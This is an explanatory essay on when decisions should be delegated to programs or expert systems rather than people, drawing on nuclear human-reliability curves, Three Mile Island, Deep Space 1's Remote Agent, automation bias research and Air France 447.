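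People are also quicker to notice a formula's blunders than their own. Dawes describes a hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a psychiatric formula because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had been shown to do better. The errors were presumably real, but a fair comparison would have counted the clinicians' errors too.

### Do experts follow rules at all?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that experts, unlike beginners, mostly don't follow rules. In their account, an expert who has seen thousands of cases recognises a situation as similar to earlier ones and sees what to do. When a knowledge engineer presses for rules, the expert falls back on the ones they learned as a student, so the resulting expert system performs like a competent student. As evidence, the brothers described a chess master who had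 to add up numbers read out to him, about one a second, while playing with only five seconds for each move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although he must have had little attention left to work through rules.

The observation about experts is probably right, and it helps explain why knowledge acquisition was so hard. But a program can reach an equally good judgement without reasoning as an expert does. The formulas that beat the clinical psychologists did not reproduce the psychologists' reasoning. Mycin also did better than a student in the blinded trial, receiving more than twice as many favourable ratings.

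The critique is stronger when applied to perception. Dawes agrees that a chess grandmaster's advantage lies in seeing which moves deserve attention, and cites this as a reason a formula can't replace the expert in deciding what to look for. Mycin worked from a summary by a doctor who had already decided what was worth recording. An operator may smell hot insulation or notice that a valve sounds wrong, but no rule can use that evidence until a sensor or a person reports it. The Dreyfus argument against delegation is therefore strongest where the important evidence is hard to put into words, and weakest where it already arrives as numbers.

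### When experience can be trusted

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when expert intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, and Klein for studying fire commanders who recognise a workable action without comparing alternatives. They largely agreed on two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had a long chance to learn those cues with prompt, clear feedback. Anaesthetists meet these conditions better than radiologists, because a patient under anaesthetic responds within minutes, while a radiologist may never hear whether a diagnosis was right. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

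Machinery often meets the condition about regularity in an emergency, because the same physics applies. Water still boils at low pressure, for example. But operators usually lack feedback. If an accident happens on average once in every 1,000 years of running a plant, an operator with a thirty-year career has about a 3% chance of ever facing it, and will have had no earlier attempt to learn from. Seniority helps very little, except through whatever the operator has learned from related but milder faults.

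A specialist who writes a rule for an accident they have never seen is predicting what would work. If the rule is wrong and the accident never happens, nobody discovers the error. Because the program applies the rule consistently, it would repeat the same mistake at every plant that uses it.

Still, the rule writer has some advantages. If 400 similar plants are running, the same accident will occur somewhere about every two and a half years, and the writer can study the reports. The writer can also take weeks over a decision that the operator must make in minutes, ask colleagues to look for mistakes, and test the rule on a simulator. Operators can train on simulators too, which gives them prompt feedback that they don't get in real life. Both uses depend on the simulator being accurate. If its designers left out the shared strainer, the rule writer and the operator will both wrongly learn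 that starting the standby pump works.

### A person and a program together

The evidence for combining a program with human judgement is disappointing, even though the program could supply consistency and the person could catch exceptions that its rules miss. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an artificial intelligence system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and the results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

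It also mattered who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the system, the combination tended to beat both. Where the system was better, adding a person tended to reduce its performance. This makes sense if the person has to decide when to trust the output, since someone who is worse at the task will often be worse at spotting the system's mistakes as well. (Automation bias, the tendency to follow a program's output without checking, can cause the opposite error.)

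Trials with language models have given similar, slightly more favourable results. In 2025 Ethan Goh and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 92 doctors made treatment decisions about written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with the usual reference sources, but GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it. In the group's earlier trial on diagnosis, the model alone had done better than doctors with access to it. Stronger models have since appeared. If they widen the gap between program and doctor, the pooled experiments suggest that a human veto will become harder to justify on accuracy alone. Both trials also used written summaries, so the doctors had no chance to notice anything at the bedside.

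In a longer Leeds series of 552 patients, which ended in August 1972, the program was still more accurate than the senior doctors, at 91.5% against 81.2%. But the doctors improved markedly as the trial went on. The share of diseased appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and the surgeons performed far fewer unnecessary operations. The trial can't show whether the program, more careful examination or the doctors' knowledge that their results were being recorded caused these improvements. After the trial closed, the figures moved back towards their old levels.

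## When is there too little time for a person to decide?

The surgeons in Leeds could often watch a patient for hours before choosing, but an operator facing the failing pump can't wait that long. Suppose the operator takes ten seconds to notice a warning light (detection), two minutes to check the inlet and work out that the pump is cavitating (diagnosis), half a minute to decide on the standby pump (choice) and twenty seconds to switch over (execution). The whole response takes three minutes. If the blades last only two minutes, the operator will be too late, however good their judgement.

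Diagnosis takes two-thirds of that time and is usually the hardest step to predict. A program that only carries out the switch saves at most twenty seconds. One that diagnoses the fault saves up to two minutes, unless the operator has to repeat the diagnosis before approving the action. Execution can matter more when somebody has to walk to a valve on the far side of the site.

### Time-reliability curves

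A time-reliability curve gives the probability that a crew has not correctly diagnosed an event by time t after the first clear sign of trouble. The best-known curve comes from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and published in 1983. Analysts use the handbook to quantify human error when they estimate a nuclear plant's risk. It gives pessimistic values for a first pass, called screening, and nominal values for actions that deserve closer study.

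| Time since the first clear sign | Chance of no correct diagnosis, screening | Chance of no correct diagnosis, nominal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| About a day | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Swain and Guttmann put wide bounds on these figures. Their nominal values for 10 to 30 minutes could be ten times too high or too low.

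The numbers are round powers of ten, which suggests that they are partly estimates. *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (Kancev and Hausherr, 2025) describes the data behind the handbook's method as judgement plus sparse measurements, largely from the 1960s and mostly from outside the nuclear industry. Kancev and Hausherr work at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, which still uses the curve.

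They also tried a later method that ideally starts from the times crews take on a simulator. It assumes that the logarithms of those times follow a bell curve, so that

p(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t / T½) / σ)

T½ is the median response time, σ measures how much response times differ between crews, and Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. *Context and human reliability analysis* (Dougherty, 1993) puts the median of Swain's curve at about four minutes. With that median and a σ of 0.7, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives a failure probability of about 9.5% at ten minutes, 1.1% at twenty and 0.2% at thirty, which is close to the handbook's nominal values.

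Bad conditions lengthen the median response time. In the version that Kancev and Hausherr describe, a serious emergency adds 44% and a poor display adds 78%. Together they raise the median from four minutes to just over ten, and the chance of failure at thirty minutes from 0.2% to about 6%. A curve based on a calm crew with good displays may therefore understate the risk in bad conditions by a factor of thirty.

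When Kancev and Hausherr used this method for the diagnosis part of 25 operator actions, one action's estimated chance of failure fell by 89% and another's rose more than elevenfold. Their estimate of how often the reactor core would be damaged fell by about a third, although nothing about the plant or its crews had changed.

### What crews did on simulators

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*, checked the handbook's curve against 18 tasks on full-scale simulators. Nine Korean crews provided the data for seven tasks, and fourteen crews at the Halden laboratory in Norway provided the rest.

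| Time available for diagnosis | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 7 of 7 on one task, 0 of 7 on another |
| 17 minutes | 7 of 14 |
| 25 minutes | 0 of 14 |
| 32 minutes | 7 of 10 on one task, 0 of 10 on another |
| 100 minutes | 9 of 9 on one task, 0 of 7 on another |

At 32 minutes the handbook's nominal failure rate is about one in a thousand, so it fits very poorly with seven failures in ten. The task matters at least as much as the time available. Halden ran each of its two accidents in a basic and a complex version, and some tasks were evidently obvious while others misled nearly everyone.

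Kim and colleagues then adjusted the results for conditions such as stress, training and teamwork, and used them to revise the curve. The revised chance of failure is higher than the handbook's when crews have between 10 and 30 minutes (2.3% instead of 1% at 20 minutes) and tends to be lower when they have less than 10. At 100 minutes it is still under 1 in 10,000, although all nine crews failed one task with that much time. An analyst who used the revised curve without adding back the effects of bad conditions would greatly underestimate the danger of a confusing accident.

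Dougherty objected to the approach because it looks objective but requires hardly any study of the task. Given plenty of time, the formula produces absurdly small chances of failure, so analysts set a minimum, which is 1 in 10,000 at Gösgen. Starting the clock at the alarm can also understate the time a crew has to decide. In an accident that drains a reactor's cooling water, for example, a trained crew knows that the first emergency supply will run out and is already waiting for the alarm that signals the switch to recirculated water.

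The NRC acknowledges that many conventional methods for estimating human reliability lack a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect its decisions. The general shape of the curve is still believable, since hardly anyone can diagnose a complicated fault in one minute and many crews can in thirty. But the value for a particular accident could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

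### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it had closed. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor, which was the correct action.

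The operators then saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system. They had been trained not to let this tank fill completely. They concluded that the system held too much water, and within five minutes of the start they had sharply cut the emergency supply. But the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so water was rising in the tank while the system as a whole was losing it. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor had a backup valve closed. About half of the core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

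The crew had a diagnosis within minutes, but it was wrong, and more time did not correct it. A curve that falls to 1 in 10,000 after an hour almost entirely leaves out this possibility. Kancev and Hausherr make the same criticism of the simulator-based method, which in effect assumes that a crew will always get the diagnosis right if it has long enough, and which doesn't explicitly cover harmful actions.

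Dougherty recounts that the accident led to new emergency procedures that start from symptoms, such as a low water level or a loss of cooling, instead of a diagnosed cause. A crew can follow them to protect the core before knowing what has failed. In effect, the operator works through written rules, much as an inference engine would.

Departing from the rules can also be right. Dougherty describes an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the procedure required a step that no nuclear plant had ever carried out. The operators held off because they were already working on a plan that would make the step unnecessary, and the plan succeeded. The utility later changed the procedure to match what they had done, but the regulator kept the plant shut for 14 months because of the violation. The operators' judgement was better than the written rule on that occasion, but they risked a meltdown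 if their plan failed, and one success is little evidence of how often such a gamble would succeed. The operators at Three Mile Island took a different kind of risk by reducing protection that was already working.

### The thirty-minute rule

Regulators generally set one fixed period during which a nuclear plant's safety must not depend on its operators, instead of calculating a separate period for each accident. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets it at about 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) tells inspectors to expect automatic protection against any fault that needs a response sooner than that.

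Suppose a pipe starts to leak and an alarm sounds one minute later. ONR counts time from the alarm, whereas the association of western European regulators counts it from the leak. The designers estimate that the crew will need 12 minutes to diagnose the leak and plan a response, then five minutes to start the emergency water. They must assume that the crew won't act before minute 30, so they can claim only that the water will be flowing by minute 35. If the reactor needs the water by minute 25, the designers must automate the supply. If diagnosis would take 40 minutes, they must assume that the crew won't act before minute 40.

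ONR states that it did not derive the thirty-minute figure from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ between events and plants. The rule is based on the premise that mistakes are most likely just after an emergency starts, when a stressed crew faces many alarms and doesn't yet understand the situation. Under the rule, designers have to provide, for example, a tank that holds enough water to last until the crew has had time to think.

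ONR also expects operators to be unable to cancel a safety system that is working correctly while the signal for it persists. They may start the system early or step in if it fails. This design would probably have kept the emergency water flowing at Three Mile Island. But if the signal were wrong, an operator who could see that would have less power to act.

The rule has exceptions. A crane driver who hears an alarm may be credited with a much faster response, because the driver is already at the controls, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right action is always to stop. Designers of simple facilities can argue that the period should not apply to them, and operators of existing plants can make that argument for individual faults. For actions outside the control room, IAEA guidance suggests 60 minutes as a possible minimum.

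The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes a standard for the same purpose, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, sets minimum times that a reactor's design must leave for operators to act after an event that shuts the reactor down automatically. If the design leaves enough time, designers may rely on an operator's action in the safety analysis. Otherwise, they must automate the action or change the design to gain time. ANS intended these times as design margins, not as targets for training crews. A 2019 edition gives methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time that manual actions need.

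The US regulator considered going further and requiring existing plants to automate some of their operators' actions. NRC's *Item B-17* records how it handled the question, which it had identified in 1978. In a 1982 estimate, its staff assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. Automating half of the early actions that operators still took, and a fifth of the later ones, would have cost the industry and the NRC about $72 million in total. It would have prevented an estimated 7,800 person-rem of radiation exposure (a dose added up over everyone exposed), at roughly $9,200 per person-rem.

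The staff warned that a closer analysis might change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction, so automation could have been a bargain or a waste of money. The NRC chose to make the operators more reliable instead of replacing them. In 2000, it closed the issue without new requirements because it judged that better training, plant-specific simulators, symptom-based procedures and a risk study of every plant had dealt with the concern.

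### A test for delegation

A fixed period is easy to enforce, but it doesn't account for the cost of needless actions. Engineers can include that cost in a simple test. Let f be the number of times a year that a safety action is needed. A person fails to act in time with probability p_h(t), the program fails with probability p_m, and each failure causes a loss L. The program also takes r extra spurious actions a year, each at a cost C.

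If a person is responsible, the expected loss each year is f × p_h(t) × L. If the program is responsible, the expected loss is f × p_m × L, plus r × C for its spurious actions. Automating is therefore cheaper when

f × (p_h(t) − p_m) × L > r × C

This test applies to a standing arrangement that managers choose before any emergency, whereas the earlier threshold for switching the pumps over applied to a single case in which the evidence was already available.

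The probability p_h(t) must cover all four steps of the response, so the crew rarely has the whole period for diagnosis. If water must flow within 30 minutes and someone needs 10 minutes to reach the valve, only 20 minutes remain for diagnosis. The handbook's nominal chance of a failed diagnosis is then 0.01, instead of 0.001 with the full 30 minutes.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A demand occurs once in 100 years (f = 0.01), and a failure costs 1,000. The program fails once in 1,000 demands and takes one extra spurious action every ten years, at a cost of 10. With the handbook's screening values for p_h, the test gives these results.

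| Time for diagnosis | p_h | Yearly gain from automating | Yearly cost of spurious actions | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 4.99 | 1 | Program |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 | About even |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 | Person |

With the nominal values, the even point comes at ten minutes instead of twenty. So whether a crew with fifteen minutes should keep the job can depend on which column is used from a table based largely on judgement.

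The two sides are equal when p_h is 0.101. Making the program ten times less reliable would raise this only to 0.11, so in this example the exact value of p_m, which is hard to establish for a complicated program, matters much less than the rate of false alarms. At these rates the program acts on ten false alarms for every real demand. Halving the number of false alarms would halve the break-even value of p_h to about 0.05. If real demands were ten times rarer, automation would be slightly worse than relying on a person, even if the person always failed.

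With the failure rates the NRC assumed for the early period, the gain is about 0.1 a year against the same harm of 1. Automation would then be worthwhile only if a failure did about 1,000 times as much harm as a spurious action, instead of 100 times. That ratio is plausible for a melted core compared with an unnecessary shutdown.

The test omits harmful actions by people, such as cutting off the water at Three Mile Island, and including them would favour the program. It also treats a rare catastrophe as equal to a series of small losses with the same average, which people who live next to the plant may not accept. Finally, it leaves out the price of building and maintaining the program, and the loss of skill among operators who no longer practise the task.

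The test also leaves out the option of sharing the job between the crew and the program. The crew could have the first ten minutes, and the program would then act if nobody had, provided enough time remained for the action to work. If the two failed independently, a demand would go unmet with probability 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.0005, which is half the program's own rate. But their failures might well not be independent, since a fact that nobody knew, such as the shared strainer, could defeat both. IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) concluded that no fully deterministic method can divide tasks between people and machines, and that some of the steps in dividing them will always need judgement.

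### Fire commanders

Some people make good decisions much faster than the handbook's curves suggest. In the 1980s, Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires, often in under a minute. In more than 80% of these decisions, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew at once what to do. The researchers found signs of commanders comparing options side by side in fewer than 12%.

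Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander matches what they see to a familiar type of fire, which suggests what should happen next and a usual course of action. They imagine carrying out that action in this building. If it seems to work, they give the order. If not, they adjust it or consider the next most typical action. Diagnosis and choice become almost a single step, which would save most of the time taken in the pump example.

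In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant's crew was spraying water on what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the living room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant could not say what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in a basement he didn't know the house had. As with the smell of hot insulation, no program could have used these clues until someone reported them.

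This is good evidence that experts can act quickly without comparing options, but weaker evidence that they are usually right. The commanders described incidents from memory, and the study did not independently measure how often their quick decisions were good or whether another action would have worked better. City fire officers also attend many fires and soon see whether the water is working, so they have the regular cues and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein later required before trusting intuition. A reactor crew, however, may never have seen the accident it faces. Three Mile Island may even have been a case of fast recognition going wrong, because the operators saw a rising water level, matched it to the danger their training had stressed and acted on that.

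Even a skilled person needs seconds to recognise a problem, and then someone still has to act. A relay that protects a power line may have to open a breaker within a fraction of a second, which is too little time for a person to decide. People can miss longer deadlines too, as in the Spanish blackout of April 2025, when manual switching to control the voltage came too late.

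## What do dangerous and tedious jobs gain from delegation, and what is left for people to do?

Besides speed, there are other reasons to hand a job to a program. Some jobs can kill the person who does them, danger may make that person think less clearly, and attention fades during long stretches in which nothing happens. All three reasons can apply during a single night shift in a mine, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others, and they don't all justify the same amount of delegation.

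### Driverless trucks in mines

Taking the driver out of a truck protects the driver even if the truck crashes as often as before. Several large mines now use a central control system to direct driverless haul trucks. These trucks are a good test of what happens when a machine takes over a dangerous job, although they are not expert systems in the strict sense.

The mining company BHP says its driverless trucks also crash less. According to AMSJ, a mine-safety magazine, the head of BHP's iron ore business in Western Australia told investors that its Jimblebar mine had 75% fewer collision incidents than the company's mines with drivers. That figure comes from a company explaining its own investment. The comparison also mixes the effect of the trucks with differences in layout and traffic between mines, and it covers collisions rather than injuries. Independent research started late, and Todd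 Pascoe's thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, was the first of its kind.

Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions* describes two crashes between driverless trucks, each of which would have involved two drivers with ordinary trucks. At Jimblebar, an empty truck lost its grip in bad weather and slid into the path of a loaded one. Two more trucks crashed at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine.

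The remaining danger falls on people who work near the trucks. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state regulator WorkSafe WA, describes a driverless truck that collided with a water cart at night. A controller had directed the truck to turn at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground, so the cart's driver did not know the truck would turn. In the regulator's Report No. 286, two trucks stopped as intended after a communications trailer failed, but they drove forward as two operators were trying to board them for manual recovery.

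### A program in charge of a spacecraft

Controllers normally send an uncrewed spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. In May 1999 NASA instead let a program called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, an experimental probe. Controllers gave the program goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine, and it worked out the commands.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the Remote Agent worked. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried out the schedule, and a third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. Livingstone used a model of how the spacecraft's components behave when they work and when they fail, whereas the pump program in the earlier example uses rules that lead from symptoms to causes. Livingstone looked for a combination of component states that would explain the readings.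 This approach can diagnose a combination of faults for which nobody wrote a rule, provided the model describes each component correctly.

The engineers simulated four faults, which Remote Agent could not distinguish from real ones. When the camera's switch stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would use. It restarted an electronics unit that had stopped working. When a sensor failed, it correctly identified the fault as being in the sensor and not in the device it measured. When a thruster stuck shut, it changed to a different set of thrusters.

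On the morning of 18 May, less than a day after taking control, the program failed to turn off the ion engine because two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. This unplanned fault stopped the experiment. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain an error of the same form in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. One part of the program checks whether anything has changed, finds nothing, and prepares to wait for a signal. If a change arrives after the check but before the wait begins, that part misses the signal and waits indefinitely.

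The error required such exact timing that it had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). But two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had found a nearly identical error in another part of the code, using a tool that checks every possible order of events.

The ground team found the cause by late afternoon and wrote a correction. The project's managers refused to send it because it had been tested too little and they judged the error unlikely to recur in a short run. On 21 May Remote Agent ran for six more hours and met the remaining objectives. This was impressive, but 35 hours in total and four staged faults can't show how it would have handled a long mission. The rescue also depended on the spacecraft being in no apparent danger, a team watching around the clock, and a single command that could switch the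 program off.

### Does danger impair judgement?

Researchers have a harder time showing that danger makes people decide badly, because they can't ethically put volunteers in serious danger. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave students multiple-choice problems and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options, and they went through them less systematically. An operator who does the same may settle on the first cause that seems to fit.

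The average effect in the laboratory is small, though. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 experiments in 2016 and found that stress made decisions slightly riskier and worse, by 0.17 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen stressed person would do worse than an unstressed one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. The stress in such experiments typically comes from tasks such as giving a speech or holding a hand in iced water. A real fire may well impair decisions more, but Klein's fire commanders often found a workable action within a minute while in real danger. Even if the effect is large, leaving the decision to an operator at a safe distance would avoid it.

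### Long watches

The evidence on monotony is much better. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer that jumped round a blank clock face once a second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. This loss of attention over time is called the vigilance decrement. Researchers have since reproduced it many times, and in some tasks it appears within about ten minutes.

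In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found that as performance declined, people became less willing to report a signal, got worse at telling it apart from the background, and more often lost attention completely.

It makes sense to give a program the job of watching a pressure gauge all night, because it will check the last reading exactly as it checked the first. Regular rest is a cheaper remedy. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. But asking someone to watch the program quickly undoes the gain from automation.

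### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work to support the claim that nobody can effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals after two hours, but they had a signal every few minutes, while a reliable control system may go wrong only once in several years. Bainbridge's answer is an automatic alarm, but someone must then notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they will, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

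Checking the program's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge writes that the person monitoring them "has been given an impossible task". If a program decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether its output looks acceptable. But if the designers chose a program because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

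Taking over from a program is also difficult because control skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge that someone rarely uses becomes harder to recall, and an operator who hasn't been running the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency gets no such time, and the plant is probably behaving unusually.

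The control system can make this worse by hiding the early signs. Suppose a controller keeps the pump's outlet pressure steady by speeding up the motor as a leak grows. The pressure gauge will look normal until the motor reaches its limit, and by then the operator will have a large leak to deal with.

Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators, unlike those of her day, would never have controlled their plants by hand before having to monitor them. Perhaps the final irony is that the most reliable systems require the most operator training, because their operators almost never get to practise.

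A recent response, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), argues that designers should not treat variation in human performance mainly as a fault to remove, because procedures and automation work only when people adapt them to the situation. This seems right about ordinary work, but it makes the loss of practice more worrying, since people can adapt them well only if they understand the process.

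### Automation bias

People using a program also make errors they would not make without it. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the program failed to report it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the program despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka measured both in an experiment that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Her report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes how 80 students used a simple flight simulator and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a program that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the program could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The table shows how many events an average student handled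 correctly, with some figures calculated by subtraction.

| Events | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the program reported correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the program missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the program gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the program followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average they guessed that the program was right about 82% of the time on each count, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy was not the reason they followed the wrong instructions.

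The students did better overall with the program, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the result as an alarming sign for modern cockpits. With the program, they got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about 6 fewer of the 12 faulty ones. The program therefore did net harm only if an error on a faulty event was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary error. If only one event in 100 had been faulty and the students had behaved the same way, that threshold would have been about 24 times. But they might have behaved differently, since people tend to check a program less when it rarely fails.

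Experience and teamwork do little to prevent automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation didn't flag (omission errors) and to follow its wrong advice (commission errors). Training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

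A program that recommends an action seems to cause more trouble than one that only describes the situation. In pooled results from 18 experiments, routine performance generally improved as the degree of automation rose, while performance after a breakdown generally got worse. The correlations were 0.51 and −0.34, where 1 means that performance always rises with automation and −1 means that it always falls. In the experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure comes from six experiments at most, and not all of those tested a breakdown. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

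Current AI advisers produce the same kinds of error. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors whose advice from a language model contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73% on diagnosis, while those who got correct advice scored 85%. Results are less consistent for cars that steer themselves under the driver's supervision. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that studies disagree, with some finding that drivers looked away from the road much more.

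### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode, in which the computers no longer prevented a stall (a loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle). The captain was resting, and two copilots had to fly by hand.

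The copilots could have safely held a suitable nose angle and engine power until the airspeed readings came back, but one of them pulled the nose up. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, which summarises the findings of the French accident investigators, BEA, neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. According to Flight Safety Foundation, it stalled and fell into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, and all 228 people on board died.

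The instruments made recovery harder. At very low measured speeds, the system treated the airspeed as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back.

The accident closely matches Bainbridge's account of a takeover. The automation stopped when its inputs conflicted, leaving the crew to handle the hardest part of the flight with no time to work out what was happening. But the copilots had never been trained in the skill they needed, so they had not exactly lost it. Other Airbus crews had also lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and kept control, so a sudden handover is dangerous, but crews can recover from it.

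### What helps

Manual practice is the obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that BEA recommended better initial and recurrent training for crews after Flight 447.

There is fairly good evidence that people lose skills they delegate to machines, though some skills fade more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, while they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, the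 share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one precancerous growth had fallen from 28% to 22%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

Practice should therefore include diagnosing faults as well as handling the controls. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general problem-solving strategies for faults that no simulator includes. She also pointed out that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence.

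Bainbridge argued that if someone must check a program's decisions in detail, the program has to reach them by a method and at a speed that person can follow, even if this is less efficient. An expert system can easily display the rules it used, but experiments on whether explanations help people catch mistakes have been discouraging. When Gagan Bansal and colleagues added explanations to an AI adviser's answers in 2021, people became more likely to accept the answers whether or not they were right. A list of rules can help a specialist who knows about the shared strainer and notices that no rule mentions it, but the list may just look thorough to someone who doesn't know.

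There is better evidence for keeping the person active. The pooled experiments suggest that where a breakdown would be serious, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions, even though this gives up the routine performance that the program would have added. Keeping people involved can also make performance worse when the task is already demanding. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid did this because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

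Telling people they are responsible does much less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect, so putting a supervisor's name on a form is unlikely to produce careful supervision.

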